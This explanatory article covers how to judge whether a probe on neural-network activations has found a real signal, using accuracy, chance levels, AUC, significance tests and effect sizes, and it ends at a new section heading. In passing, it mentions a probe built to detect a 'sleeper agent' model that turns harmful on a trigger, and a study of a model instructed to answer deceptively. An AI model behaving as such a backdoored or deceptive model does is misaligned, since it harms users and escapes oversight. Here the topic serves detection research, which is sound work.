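# Judging Whether a Probe Has Found a Signal: Accuracy, Chance Level and AUC

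## What do probe accuracy, chance level and AUC each measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's list. A language model computes one such list at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The list for one input at one layer and one position is called a representation. It usually contains thousands of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them.

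A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a network's representation as input and predicts a label chosen by the researcher, such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is favourable. The researcher runs the network on a set of labelled inputs, saves the representations and trains only the probe. If the probe then predicts the label well on inputs it was not trained on, the researcher concludes that the property is decodable from the representation. The researcher usually supports this conclusion with an accuracy or an AUC, both of which are easy to compute but also easy to overinterpret.

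### Training a probe and scoring it

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers that measure a network's temperature in many places at once without disturbing it. The paper studied image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong, with almost steady improvement in between. A layer cannot add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked, so the probes improved because the information became easier for a simple classifier to use. A linear probe therefore measures whether information is present in a form that a linear classifier can use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes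 this from whether the information is present at all, since a representation can contain information that no linear probe recovers.

For a task with two labels, positive and negative, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the representation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single constant. The dot product w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. Training consists of finding the w and b that best separate the positive examples from the negative ones. To turn a score into a label the researcher also needs a threshold, and the probe labels an example positive when its score lies above it. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible representations, the score grows as h moves along that direction, and the threshold is a flat boundary across it.

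Most probes are logistic regressions, which also convert the raw score to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as an estimated probability. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. The conversion never changes which of two examples scores higher.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical set-up. In one task, a language model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict of true or false. The researchers saved the model's representation at every layer at the end of each reasoning step, and paired each representation with the final verdict. They then trained a logistic regression for each layer on 80% of the data and reported its accuracy on the other 20%. Probing every layer is common because nobody knows beforehand which one to read, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes probing every token position as well.

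A linear probe has one weight for every activation. With 4,000 activations and 1,000 training examples, it can almost always find weights that label all 1,000 correctly, even if someone assigned the labels by coin toss. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem, called overfitting, as learning the part of the noise that is peculiar to the training data. Alain and Bengio warned that an overfitted probe yields meaningless measurements. The score that counts therefore comes from the held-out 20% of examples, which the researcher sets aside before training and uses only to score the finished probe.

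Neuroscientists had settled on the same routine for brain recordings, where it is called decoding. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe the usual version, cross-validation, in *Decoding the Brain*. The researcher splits the recordings into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. The score is the average across these tests.

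### Accuracy, base rate and chance level

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly at its threshold. A reader can learn very little from accuracy alone, because even a classifier whose predictions are unrelated to the labels gets some of them right. The number it gets right depends on the base rate, the share of examples that are positive.

Suppose the base rate is p, and a guesser answers "positive" a fraction q of the time without regard to the example. The guesser is right about a positive example with probability q and about a negative one with probability 1 − q, so

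expected accuracy = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

If p is one half, this comes to one half whatever q is, so it makes no difference whether you guess "positive" always, never or by coin toss. The chance level of a balanced binary task, where each label applies to half of the examples, is therefore 50%. If instead 90% of the examples are positive, always answering "positive" scores 90%, and a probe with an accuracy of 88% does worse than that.

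The formula gives an expected value. On any particular test set, a guesser will score somewhat above or below 50%. Statistical tests are used to determine how far above 50% a score must be before luck is an unlikely explanation.

### Moving the threshold

Take a held-out test with five positive and five negative examples, and a probe that gives them these scores:

- positives: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3
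- negatives: 0.8, 0.48, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe labels three of the five positives correctly (0.9, 0.7 and 0.6) and four of the five negatives (all but 0.8). Seven out of ten are right, so the accuracy is 70%.

The threshold does not have to be 0.5. A higher threshold produces fewer true positives and fewer false positives, and a lower one produces more of both. The true positive rate is the share of positive examples that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples that do. The table shows both rates as the threshold drops past one example at a time.

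| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

Plotting each row's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the probe labels nothing positive, and ends at the top right, where it labels everything positive. A perfect probe's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. For a guesser who answers "positive" a fraction q of the time regardless of class, both rates equal q, so varying q traces the diagonal.

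On a balanced task, accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. That difference is the ROC curve's height above the diagonal at the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7, the same 70% as before.

AUC is the area under the curve. In the example, the curve rises by 0.2 each time the threshold passes a positive and moves right by 0.2 each time the threshold passes a negative. Each move to the right adds a strip 0.2 wide, and the five strips have heights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1. The heights sum to 3.6, so the area is 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72.

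We can also get this number by comparing every positive with every negative and counting the pairs in which the positive scores higher, which better explains what the number means. One positive outscores the negative at 0.8, three outscore the one at 0.48, four outscore the one at 0.4, and all five outscore the negatives at 0.2 and 0.1. The positive therefore scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, or 0.72. The two methods agree because the height of the strip at each negative example is the share of positives that outscore it, and the area averages those shares. AUC is therefore the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half.

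Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation of AUC to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans formed 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The reader gave the abnormal scan the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half, the AUC was (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no assumption about how they are distributed within each class.

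AUC, which some papers call AUROC, is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for an uninformative one at any base rate, since an uninformative probe is as likely to put a pair in the wrong order as in the right one. Accuracy and AUC measure different things, but they are easy to confuse because accuracy on a balanced task is also 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for an uninformative one. In the ten-score example, the accuracy of 70% is the share of single examples on the right side of one particular threshold, while the AUC of 0.72 is the share of pairs in the right order and doesn't depend on a threshold.

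### Four claims that a score may have to carry

Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagines an experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. There is no answer until one knows what to compare it with. The score depends on the probe, on the examples used to train and test it, on the network, and on the data that shaped the network. It also depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, and researchers have used probe scores to support at least four different conclusions:

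1. The score is not luck. A guesser would rarely do as well on this test.
2. The signal is large. The two classes are far apart, and not merely distinguishable.
3. The signal comes from the representation and concerns the named property.
4. The network uses the information when it produces its output.

A probe can beat chance reliably and still find very little. If it gets 52% right on a million balanced examples, luck doesn't explain the result, but the probe is only two percentage points above the 50% chance level.

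A probe can score well without detecting the property it was trained to find. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, describe a probe for parts of speech that may really be detecting how common each word is, since the two are correlated. A flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising, which researchers check for using control tasks with random labels. Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain decoding. Decoders can tell from scans of the primary visual cortex which line orientation a person is looking at. Neurons there that respond to the same orientation lie together in columns, but in humans the columns are only about 2 mm across and a typical scan averages over larger blocks, so the decoder can hardly be reading the columns directly. It may be picking up slight sampling biases,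 a large-scale bias in how the region maps the visual field, or activity from the edges of the picture. So although the region represents orientation and the decoder predicts it, nobody can be sure that the first explains the second. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decodability is a poor guide to what the brain represents.

Decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. Glaser and colleagues point out that a powerful enough decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, though classifying images is not the retina's main purpose. Barez and colleagues note that a network can likewise carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

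The direct way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is to intervene on the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a representation down into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each one lines up with the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give just 0.6. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists from the running model flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe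 flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The contrast was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested the deletions on the other half. The probe's own features therefore had some effect on the answers, but its weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

Deleting information from a network can also fail to show whether the network uses it. The output may stay the same because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues do not accept an unchanged output as proof that the information is unused.

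For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model itself relies on the direction that a probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, makes it behave harmfully. The probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. Someone using it as an alarm only needs it to go off at the right moments. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* likewise treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims.

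What follows covers the first three claims. Accuracy and AUC, however high, cannot settle the fourth, because both can be computed without changing what the network does.

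## How far above 50% must a score be to rule out luck?

To rule out luck, we have to work out how often guessing would score at least as well as the probe on the same test set. This is easiest when the researcher fixes the probe, including its layer and threshold, before scoring it once on a test set that had no influence on those choices. Picking the best of many layers by test score makes a high score by luck more likely, so the minimum scores given below are then too low.

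### The binomial threshold

If a probe's outputs are unrelated to the labels, each test item amounts to a coin toss. With N independent items, the number of right answers has a binomial distribution:

P(k or more right) = [C(N, k) + C(N, k+1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of N. This probability is the p-value of a score of k right answers. By convention, researchers call a score statistically significant if its p-value is 5% or less. The test is one-sided, because only scores above 50% count in the probe's favour.

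The threshold is the smallest k with a p-value of at most 5%. On 100 test items, a guesser gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time and 59 or more right 4.4% of the time, so the probe needs at least 59. The table gives the same calculation for other test sets and the accuracy needed for a stricter 1% test.

| Test items | Right answers needed (5% test) | Accuracy needed (5% test) | Accuracy needed (1% test) |
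|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 80% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 70% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 63% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 53.8% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% | 51.2% |

For large test sets, the threshold for the 5% test is about 50% plus 82/√N percentage points, where N is the number of test items. This is because a guesser's accuracy is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. Halving the margin above 50% takes four times as many items.

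Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, urged neuroscientists to use this calculation because many brain-decoding studies had simply compared their accuracies with 50%. Their table gives 58% for 100 items, 56% for 200 and 53.6% for 500, each one item lower than the figures above. The difference comes from the software function they used. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, explains that this function returns the smallest number of right answers at which the cumulative probability reaches 95%. A guesser gets 58 or fewer out of 100 right at least 95% of the time, so a probe has to score above 58%. If 58% itself counted as a pass, a guesser would pass 6.7% of the time.

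Combrisson and Jerbi also showed that classifiers can score well above 50% by luck when the data set is small. They generated 100 data sets of pure noise, gave the samples arbitrary labels, and cross-validated three common kinds of classifier on 24 to 500 samples. With fewer than 100 samples, some accuracies reached 70%. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation 20 times made almost no difference. They found the same thing in real recordings of brain activity from before a stimulus appeared, when the activity could not yet carry any information about it.

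A score below the threshold doesn't show that the signal is absent. A probe whose true accuracy is 55% will reach 59 out of 100 only about a quarter of the time. A large enough test set, though, will reveal almost any advantage. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2016) proved in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed amount, however small, the probability of detecting that advantage approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

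### The same calculation for AUC

AUC needs its own formula because it counts pairs of one positive and one negative, and these pairs are not independent. One high-scoring negative can put its pairs with many positives in the wrong order. Working with ranks avoids this problem. If we sort all m positives and n negatives together by score and number them upwards from 1 for the lowest, the number of pairs in the right order equals the sum of the positives' ranks minus m(m+1)/2.

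Without a signal, the positives' ranks are a random draw of m numbers from 1 to m+n. The sum of such a draw has a variance of mn(m+n+1)/12. AUC is the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by mn, so its standard error when there is no signal is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The formula assumes that no two items tie, but it holds for any distribution of scores. Once each class has a dozen or so items, a normal approximation is good enough, and the threshold for a 5% test is 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors. With equal classes, the threshold is 0.595 for 100 items, 0.567 for 200, 0.530 for 1,000 and 0.510 for 10,000. With unequal classes, the standard error depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. It is 0.068 for 20 positives and 180 negatives, compared with 0.041 for 100 of each.

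Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested whether language models reject engineering problems that are physically impossible, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. To check whether the number printed in the problem, a load or a speed, revealed which problems were impossible, they used that number by itself as the score. They got AUCs between 0.48 and 0.57, which they describe as near chance.

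Their main set has 20 impossible and 20 possible beams, so the standard error is √(41/4,800) = 0.092, and the threshold is 0.65. An AUC of 0.57 is only 0.76 standard errors above 0.5, and a guesser would do at least as well more than a fifth of the time. "Near chance" is a fair description, but the test could not have ruled out a modest giveaway, because if the number's true AUC were 0.60, a test of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. The test would easily detect a giveaway as large as those behind the AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 that Yang and Wang found on the problems from their own earlier study.

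### The permutation test

A permutation test replaces these formulas with a simulation. The researcher breaks any link between scores and labels by shuffling the labels, and sees what scores come out. For a probe that is already trained, it works as follows:

1. Compute the probe's accuracy or AUC on the test set.
2. Shuffle the labels among the test items and leave the probe's outputs where they are.
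3. Compute the accuracy or AUC again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999. The resulting scores form the null distribution.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

The added 1 counts the real arrangement of the labels, which is one of the arrangements that could have come up. It also keeps the p-value above zero. In Combrisson and Jerbi's example, a score that beats all 99 shuffles has a p-value of 1/100.

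The ten-item test from earlier, with an AUC of 0.72 and an accuracy of 70%, is small enough that we can calculate exact p-values. There are 252 ways to assign five positive labels to the ten scores. Of these, 39 give an AUC of 0.72 or more, for a p-value of 15%. At the threshold of 0.5, 66 give an accuracy of 70% or more, for a p-value of 26%, so neither result rules out luck.

Kim and colleagues call this version a half-permutation, because it shuffles only the labels of the half of the data held out for testing. It takes little computation because the probe doesn't have to be retrained. With cross-validation, the researcher has to shuffle the labels of the whole data set and repeat all the training and testing for each shuffle, which takes more computation. In *Statistics for MVPA*, a lecture on brain decoding, Hebart recommends the binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation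 test with it. In cross-validation, each item helps to train the classifiers that are tested on other items, so the errors are no longer independent. Combrisson and Jerbi cite work showing that binomial p-values are then too small, and that the discrepancy can be serious with fewer than 100 items. On their own simulated noise, though, 10,000 shuffles gave thresholds only slightly stricter than the binomial ones.

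### Test items that belong together

The binomial formula, the standard error of AUC and the shuffling of individual labels all require independent test items, but the items in a probe's test set are often not independent. A researcher may write ten paraphrases of every statement, or save a representation at every token of a text that has only one label. Paraphrases share a label and produce similar representations, so the probe gives them similar scores and tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong.

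Suppose a test set contains 100 statements in ten paraphrases each, and a useless probe always gives all ten the same answer. The 1,000 items then amount to only 100 coin tosses. A researcher who looks up 1,000 in the table will accept any accuracy of 52.7% or more. The useless probe reaches that accuracy whenever it is right about at least 53 of the 100 statements, which happens 31% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

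Usually the paraphrases agree only partly. If the groups have g items each, and r is the correlation between being right about one item and being right about another in the same group, then N items are worth about

N / (1 + (g − 1)·r)

independent ones. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 items are worth 182, and the accuracy needed is about 56%.

A permutation test does not require an estimate of r. The researcher shuffles the labels between statements, giving all ten paraphrases of a statement the same new label. If each group contains both labels, as with a statement and its negation, the researcher instead tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels. Both methods produce only arrangements that would have been equally likely if there were no signal.

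Error bars are often computed with the bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how much the score varies. The bootstrap has to draw whole statements with all their paraphrases, because drawing paraphrases individually makes the error bars too narrow.

### One person's threshold and the average of a group

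In brain decoding, the groups are usually people. Hebart separates two questions: whether a decoder beats chance for one person, and whether its average score across many people does. A threshold that is right for one person is much too strict for the average, and using it there can make a real signal look like chance.

Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, while people judged whether photographs showed pain. They trained one classifier to tell painful from neutral scenes and another to tell painful from neutral faces. In cross-validation on 62 people, accuracy was 61% for scenes and 67% for faces. When 27 people came back at least six weeks later for a second recording, accuracy on the new data fell to 50.3% for scenes and 52.8% for faces. Mari and colleagues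 concluded that neither classifier exceeded chance.

For the faces, their own figures support the opposite conclusion. Each person contributed roughly 125 usable trials to each task, and Combrisson and Jerbi's method puts the threshold for that many trials at about 57%. Mari and colleagues compared the average accuracy of all 27 people with this threshold and found it significantly lower. But 57% is what one lucky guesser might score on 125 trials. The average of 27 guessers stays much closer to 50%, so the average should be compared with 50%, using the spread between people to measure how far luck could move it. The 27 accuracies for faces had a standard deviation of 3.95 percentage points, so their average has a standard error of 3.95/√27, or 0.76 points. The average was 52.8%, which is 3.7 standard errors above 50%, and luck would produce that less than once in a thousand tries.

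The scene classifier's accuracy was at chance, but its average AUC was 0.554, which is 4.6 standard errors above 0.5. It labelled most scenes painful, including most of the neutral ones, so its threshold evidently didn't suit the new recordings. A bad threshold lowers accuracy without affecting AUC. Both results show a signal, though one far too weak to be useful for reading a single trial.

The same laboratory had made this comparison in an earlier experiment, in which people only looked at the pictures. In *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested their classifiers on 51 new people. The face classifier averaged 54.7%, and 16 of the 51 people passed their individual thresholds, when two or three would be expected to pass by luck. The scene classifier had scored 80% in cross-validation but scored 28% on the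 new people, with an AUC of 0.27. A score of 28% is as hard to explain by luck as 72%. The researchers attribute the result to noisy recordings, but noise moves a score towards 50%. Something systematic, in the recordings or in how the team processed them, must have reversed the pattern. A one-sided test does not detect such reversals, so a score far below 50% deserves separate investigation.

### Why accuracy is a weak test statistic

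A researcher can test for a signal with either accuracy or AUC, but accuracy usually needs more test items to detect it. To derive the size of the difference in a simple case, suppose that half of the N test items are positive and that the probe's scores are normally distributed in each class, with the same standard deviation and with class means d standard deviations apart.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold halfway between the two class means is d/2 from each, so the expected accuracy is Φ(d/2). The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the expected AUC is Φ(d/√2). For small x, Φ(x) is close to 0.5 + x/√(2π), which gives the second column of this table. The third column comes from the formulas above. The first row is for the t-test, which compares the two class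 means directly and is the best available test under these assumptions.

| Statistic | Expected rise above its no-signal value | Standard error without a signal | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (t-test) | d | 2/√N | 0.500·d√N |
| AUC | d/(2√π) = 0.282d | 1/√(3N) = 0.577/√N | 0.489·d√N |
| Accuracy | d/(2√(2π)) = 0.199d | 1/(2√N) = 0.5/√N | 0.399·d√N |

AUC varies slightly more by luck than accuracy does, but the same signal raises it by much more. The last column determines a test's power, which is its probability of detecting the signal. That column grows with the square root of N, so the number of items needed for a given power is inversely proportional to the square of its coefficient. Relative to the t-test, AUC has an efficiency of (0.489/0.500)², or 3/π = 0.955, and accuracy has an efficiency of (0.399/0.500)², or 2/π = 0.637. The ratio of these efficiencies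 is 1.5, so accuracy needs 1.5 times as many test items as AUC for the same power.

For example, if d is 0.2, the true accuracy is 54% and the true AUC is 0.556. To have an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, the researcher needs about 620 items with a t-test, 650 with AUC and 970 with accuracy.

Accuracy is less efficient because it records only which side of the threshold a score is on, not how far from it. How much this matters depends on the shape of the distributions. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, accuracy needs fewer items than AUC. If the threshold is in the wrong place, as with the EEG scenes, accuracy may not reveal the signal at all.

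Another weakness of accuracy in small samples is that it moves in steps. With 20 items, the lowest passing score is 15, and a guesser scores 15 or higher only 2.1% of the time. The test is therefore stricter than its nominal 5% level and misses more real signals.

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared accuracy with tests that use no classifier. The best known is Hotelling's T² test, an extension of the t-test to data with more than one dimension, which measures the distance between the two class averages while allowing for correlations between the dimensions. In each simulation they drew 40 samples with 23 dimensions, shifted one class by the same amount in every dimension, and ran a permutation test with 300 shuffles on each statistic. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of three signal strengths, one of them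 zero. Every test's false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Hotelling-type tests adapted to many dimensions found the signal more often than cross-validated accuracy did, most visibly at the middle strength. The advantage shrank with heavy-tailed noise and disappeared when the signal lay in a direction where correlated data vary little.

Rosenblatt and colleagues saw a similar gap in brain scans of about 200 people who had each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A Hotelling-type test found 1,232 regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound, while a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy found 441. The loss of information probably contributes more to this gap than the coarse steps of accuracy, which they list first among the causes. Breaking ties at random, the usual remedy for coarse steps, helped only a little in their simulations.

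Rosenblatt and colleagues also state that a linear classifier's accuracy needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as Hotelling's test. They deduced this figure, 2π, from the 2016 preprint of the paper by Kim and colleagues, not from their own simulations. The later version of that paper gives a much smaller factor of at least √π, or 1.77, for normal data in which the number of dimensions grows with the number of samples. The relative efficiency is at most 1/√π = 0.564, which is the product of √(2/π), from counting right answers, and √(1/2), from using half of the data for training and the other half for testing. The first factor also appears, squared, in the derivation above. Neither factor is squared here, because additional data improve the classifier as well as the test, so the signal in standard errors grows with N instead of √N.

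So using accuracy does reduce power, but much less than the figure of 6.3 suggests. Kim and colleagues also note that Hotelling's test is undefined when there are more dimensions than samples, although variants of it are defined. This limitation matters for language models. They recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the researcher can say in advance what kind of difference to expect. When data are plentiful and highly structured, as with images, and nobody can specify the difference beforehand, they recommend using the accuracy of a flexible classifier.

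A test can also use the classifier's scores instead of counting its correct predictions. Kim and colleagues trace this idea to Friedman, who in 2004 proposed scoring every item with a classifier and comparing the two groups' scores with a rank test such as Mann-Whitney, which is equivalent to testing the AUC. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the classifier's estimated probabilities. These approximate the likelihood ratio, the most powerful statistic for telling two known distributions apart, so in large samples the test should avoid the loss of power that comes with using accuracy.

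All of these comparisons assume that the researcher wants to know whether the two classes differ at all. Rosenblatt and colleagues concede that this is sometimes the wrong question. In a brain-computer interface or a medical diagnosis, people need to know that a particular classifier can extract the information, and only a test of accuracy can show that. A probe intended to run as an alarm at a threshold chosen beforehand should likewise be judged by its accuracy at that threshold, even if measuring it takes 50% more test items.

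## If a score beats chance, how large is the signal?

A p-value doesn't measure the size of the signal, because it also depends on the number of test items. On a balanced task with N independent test items, an accuracy of a lies

z = (2a − 1)·√N

standard errors above 50%, and a larger z means a smaller p-value. A probe with an accuracy of 51% passes the 5% test once there are about 7,000 items. With 100,000 items its p-value is below one in a billion, although it still gets 49 out of every 100 examples wrong. A probe that gets 15 out of 20 right has a much less impressive p-value of 2.1%, but its accuracy is 75%.

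An effect size measures how strong a relation is, rather than how sure we are that it exists. Accuracy and AUC are effect sizes, and a confidence interval shows how precisely they have been measured. For an accuracy of 51% on 100,000 items, the 95% interval runs from 50.7% to 51.3%, so the signal is tiny. For 15 correct out of 20, it runs from 53% to 89%, so the signal could be slight or strong.

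### The case of unconscious lie detection

Researchers confused the two in a well-publicised psychology experiment. *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney, 2014) reported that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched interviews with suspects, some of whom had stolen a $100 bill and all of whom denied it. When participants said who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time. They then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into the categories "lie" and "truth". Before each word, a suspect's photograph appeared too briefly for them to notice. They sorted words 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the photograph matched the word, for example when a liar's face came before "deceitful". The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the researchers took it as evidence of accurate unconscious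 judgments.

Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, reanalysed the data, which the original team had made public. They reasoned that if the unconscious judgments were accurate, a single reaction time should reveal whether the photograph had matched the word. They tried to classify each participant's trials by calling the fast ones matches and the slow ones mismatches, and set the threshold in three ways:

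- At the participant's median reaction time, which is the best threshold if reaction times follow a normal or lognormal distribution, the average accuracy was 50.6%.
- With a threshold trained on a random half of the trials and tested on the other half, it was 49.3%.
- With the threshold that worked best on the very trials being scored, it was 53.7%. This is an over-optimistic figure that no single threshold per participant could beat.

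Even the last figure is no better than the 54% that the original paper had called incompetence when people judge lies consciously.

The p-value and the accuracies differ so much because they depend on different standard deviations. One participant's reaction times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds, so the times for the two kinds of trial overlapped almost completely. The significance test compared averages from 66 participants, each with about 180 trials of each kind. The standard error of the difference was therefore only about 2 milliseconds, less than half the 4.4-millisecond difference itself. More trials would have shrunk the standard error further without making any single trial easier to classify.

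The difference in means is 4.4/146.5, or 0.03 standard deviations. For normal scores, the formula Φ(d/2) from the comparison of test statistics gives an accuracy of Φ(0.015), or 50.6%, the same as the median threshold achieved. This accuracy is probably not luck. The participants' individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points, so 50.6% is 1.9 standard errors above chance, enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The photographs affected reaction times, but too little to help tell a liar from an honest suspect.

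The original paper made this mistake even though it reported an effect size, a Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.27. Franz and von Luxburg point out that this d used the standard deviation between participants' averages, each taken over hundreds of trials. It measures how consistently people showed the effect. The d for single trials was 0.03. Someone who trains a probe ten times with different random seeds can make the same mistake. If accuracy averages 51% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, the effect size across runs is 5, which is very large, but the probe is still nearly useless on any one example.

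*Number processing outside awareness* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with birth weights. Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average, a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight would be right about 55% of the time. Yet in a sample of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the average weights would differ by almost ten standard errors.

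The same reasoning was common in research on unconscious perception. Zerweck and colleagues report that their group reanalysed 15 influential studies and found that, in most of them, indirect measures such as reaction time were no more sensitive than people's direct answers. They again found no advantage for reaction times in their own three experiments with briefly flashed numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that ten Brinke and colleagues declined an invitation to write a rebuttal and hoped that methodological experts would continue the discussion. Franz and von Luxburg don't claim that unconscious processing is impossible. The brain may well hold information that reaction times barely reflect, but a significant difference in reaction times is not evidence that it holds much.

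### Four scales for the same signal

The distance between the class means, in standard deviations of the scores within a class, is called d-prime. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, explains that d-prime and Cohen's d are the same quantity when both classes have the same standard deviation. For normal scores, the earlier formulas, Φ(d/2) for accuracy and Φ(d/√2) for AUC, can also be turned round. Writing z for the inverse of Φ,

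d-prime = 2·z(accuracy) = √2·z(AUC)

For an accuracy of 75%, z is 0.674, so d-prime is 1.35 and the AUC is Φ(0.954), or 0.83.

| Best accuracy | d-prime | AUC | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.0003 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

Between chance and perfect performance, AUC is always higher than accuracy for the same signal. So an AUC of 0.83 for one probe and an accuracy of 75% for another don't show that either is better.

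The last column comes from information theory. Someone who doesn't know the label of an example on a balanced task lacks exactly one bit of information. If the probe is equally often wrong about positives and negatives, its prediction supplies

1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

of that bit. Near chance this is roughly 2.9·(a − 0.5)², so doubling the margin above 50% quadruples the information. A probe at 75% has five times the margin of a probe at 55% and supplies 26 times as much information.

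The condition about equal errors matters. A probe that detects half of the positives and never labels a negative as positive also has an accuracy of 75%, but its predictions supply 0.31 bits instead of 0.19, because every positive prediction is certain to be correct. The column also counts only the information in the predicted label. The raw score contains more, because it distinguishes borderline cases from clear ones. With normally distributed scores and a d-prime of 0.25, the raw score supplies about 0.011 bits, compared with 0.007 for the label alone.

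### Converting between accuracy and AUC without a normal curve

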